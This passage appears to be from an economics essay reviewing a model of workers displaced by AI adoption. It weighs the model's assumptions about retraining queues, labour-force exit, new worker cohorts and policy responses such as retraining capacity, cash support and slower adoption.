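Doubling the retraining queue from 5 to 10 percent hardly increases the number of people who finish retraining, so nearly all the extra people only lengthen the wait. Workers weigh staying in the queue against leaving the labour force. Longer waits make staying less attractive, and so does lower pay in the jobs they are training for. Pay there falls because many other retrained workers arrive at the same time. With faster AI adoption, more than three times as many people leave the labour force permanently.

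### How far to trust the model

The 8 percent is an input to the model, not a prediction. Levy Yeyati took it from the January 2024 survey of displaced workers and adjusted the model to reproduce it at the slower speed. It is the share of displaced workers who were neither working nor looking for work on the survey date, but who had received unemployment benefits or worked since losing their jobs. Some of them have probably gone back to work since the survey.

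In the model, nobody who leaves the labour force ever returns, which is probably too pessimistic. Many Americans who were outside the labour force in 2011 were working by 2019. Some of the 26 percent who would leave during the transition, when many people are competing for jobs, might also return once there was less competition. The figure is therefore better read as the share who would leave than as the share who would never work again.

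Retraining capacity is even less certain, because nobody has measured it. If the limit were half as high, the share of displaced workers who exit would rise from 24 to 45 percent instead of from 8 to 26. The Department of Labor's main programme trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who lose their jobs find new ones without formal training. Employers already lay off about 1 percent of their workers a month, or roughly 12 percent a year, which is more than the peak in the faster scenario. But most of those people can look for the same kind of job again, and people displaced by AI may not be able to.

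Levy Yeyati also assumes that automating 35 percent of work displaces 35 percent of workers. Papanikolaou's objection applies here, since firms may use AI for part of a job and keep the worker. Lower displacement would make the queue much less of a problem. If 25 percent of workers were eventually displaced, peak displacement with faster adoption would be 6.25 percent of the workforce a year.

It is also unclear which speed is closer to reality. Manning and Aguirre cite a survey in which the share of American workers using AI language models rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 38 percent a year later. If all workers eventually use them, that rise implies a κ of about 0.36, close to the slower scenario. If only half ever do, κ would be about 0.75, and adoption would go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in about six years. The survey measures how many workers use AI, and AI could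 replace workers more slowly or more quickly than they adopt it.

The model may be too optimistic in assuming that everyone who finishes retraining gets a job. It assumes there is always demand for human work, although pay in the remaining jobs falls as more people move into them. With slower adoption, the model's equation for pay implies that pay in these jobs ends up about 22 percent below where it began. This leaves out any boost the jobs might get from productivity gains elsewhere. Many workers could therefore suffer lasting losses without leaving the labour force.

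*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Levy Yeyati's summary, it shows that automation can be too fast when displaced workers are slow to move to other work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Loans or income support would help directly in that case, but money alone would not shorten a retraining queue and could even lengthen it by making the wait more bearable.

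### Whether new cohorts would fill the gap

When displaced workers leave the workforce for good, total employment falls only if employers run out of other people to hire, because the jobs those workers can't get may go to someone else. In Levy Yeyati's model employers do run out, because nobody new ever joins the workforce, whereas real economies gain new workers every year.

Many of those who leave the labour force are also close to retirement. In the survey behind the 8 percent figure, people aged 55 to 67 were 21 percent of displaced workers but nearly half of those who had left the labour force, because 18 percent of them had left, compared with 4 percent of those under 35. All of them would reach 67 within twelve years anyway. If young people can find work, much of the fall in employment would disappear within a decade or so, and most of the rest within a working lifetime.

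The loss could continue if young people never got the chance to learn a trade. Novices often learn by doing simple tasks for experienced people, and those tasks may be the easiest to automate. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explores a technology that instead creates new tasks for novices. Suppose machines do six of a job's ten tasks and a novice does the other four. If two new tasks suited to novices replace two of the machines' tasks, the novice does six. Firms adopt the new technology only if novices are productive enough at the new tasks.

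History gives reason for optimism that job loss to AI would not be permanent. Young women who reached working age after dial telephones replaced many operators in their cities mostly found other jobs. The recent shortfall of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is concerning, but most of the missing workers appear to be in other jobs.

For these reasons, the last premise is hard to defend on its own. If employers still want as many workers as before, new cohorts should eventually fill the jobs, so the case for permanently lower employment depends almost entirely on the first premise. The case that many displaced workers would never fully recover is much stronger and doesn't depend on that premise.

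### What policy could change

When spending is weak, government spending and lower interest rates can restore demand for workers, as they did in the 1960s. They would do little for people whom machines can replace more cheaply, and central banks may struggle to tell the two cases apart. If demand for human work fell permanently, governments could still share out the income, which would replace lost pay without restoring jobs. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone receives.

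Retraining could help displaced workers move to other occupations. Levy Yeyati cites research by Hyman and colleagues suggesting that it can do this for workers exposed to AI. But people who enrol in training may have better prospects to begin with, and helping one jobseeker can make it harder for another to find work, as the French experiment showed. Cash seems to help too. According to Manning and Aguirre, displaced workers who received a lump sum were more likely than others to find permanent jobs, and the effect was twice as large for those short of money. But the evidence that cash leads to higher pay is weak and inconsistent.

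The best evidence on keeping people in the labour force comes from research on unemployment benefits. Among Americans who had been out of work for at least six months between 2007 and 2011, about 9.3 percent left the labour force each month. Valletta found that ten more weeks of benefits lowered that rate by about half a percentage point but had little effect on how many people found work, so the benefits mostly kept people looking for longer. This is more useful when hiring is about to recover.

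More retraining places would also help, by shortening everyone's wait. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more person displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Firms do not pay this cost, so they may automate at the worst time even when waiting would be better for society. Doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost at the peak to 0.31 years. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the queue, and there is little evidence on how quickly governments could add places that lead to jobs.

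Slowing adoption would also shorten the queue, but it would delay the benefits of AI. In the model, the benefits of the faster transition outweigh its harms if AI's remaining productivity gain is at least 7.2 percent. Levy Yeyati compares this threshold with gains of 4.1 and 9.4 percent, based on low and high OECD estimates, so the faster transition could be either worse or better than a slower one. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent, and the faster transition would then be better even with the low estimate.

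The calculation values the free time of people who leave the labour force at 58 percent of the earnings they give up. That figure comes from an experiment with unemployed job applicants and may be too high for people who wanted to keep working. At 30 percent, the gain needed rises to 9.5 percent, slightly more than the high estimate. The calculation also gives no extra weight to displaced workers' losses, so a government that gave them more weight would have a stronger case for slowing down.
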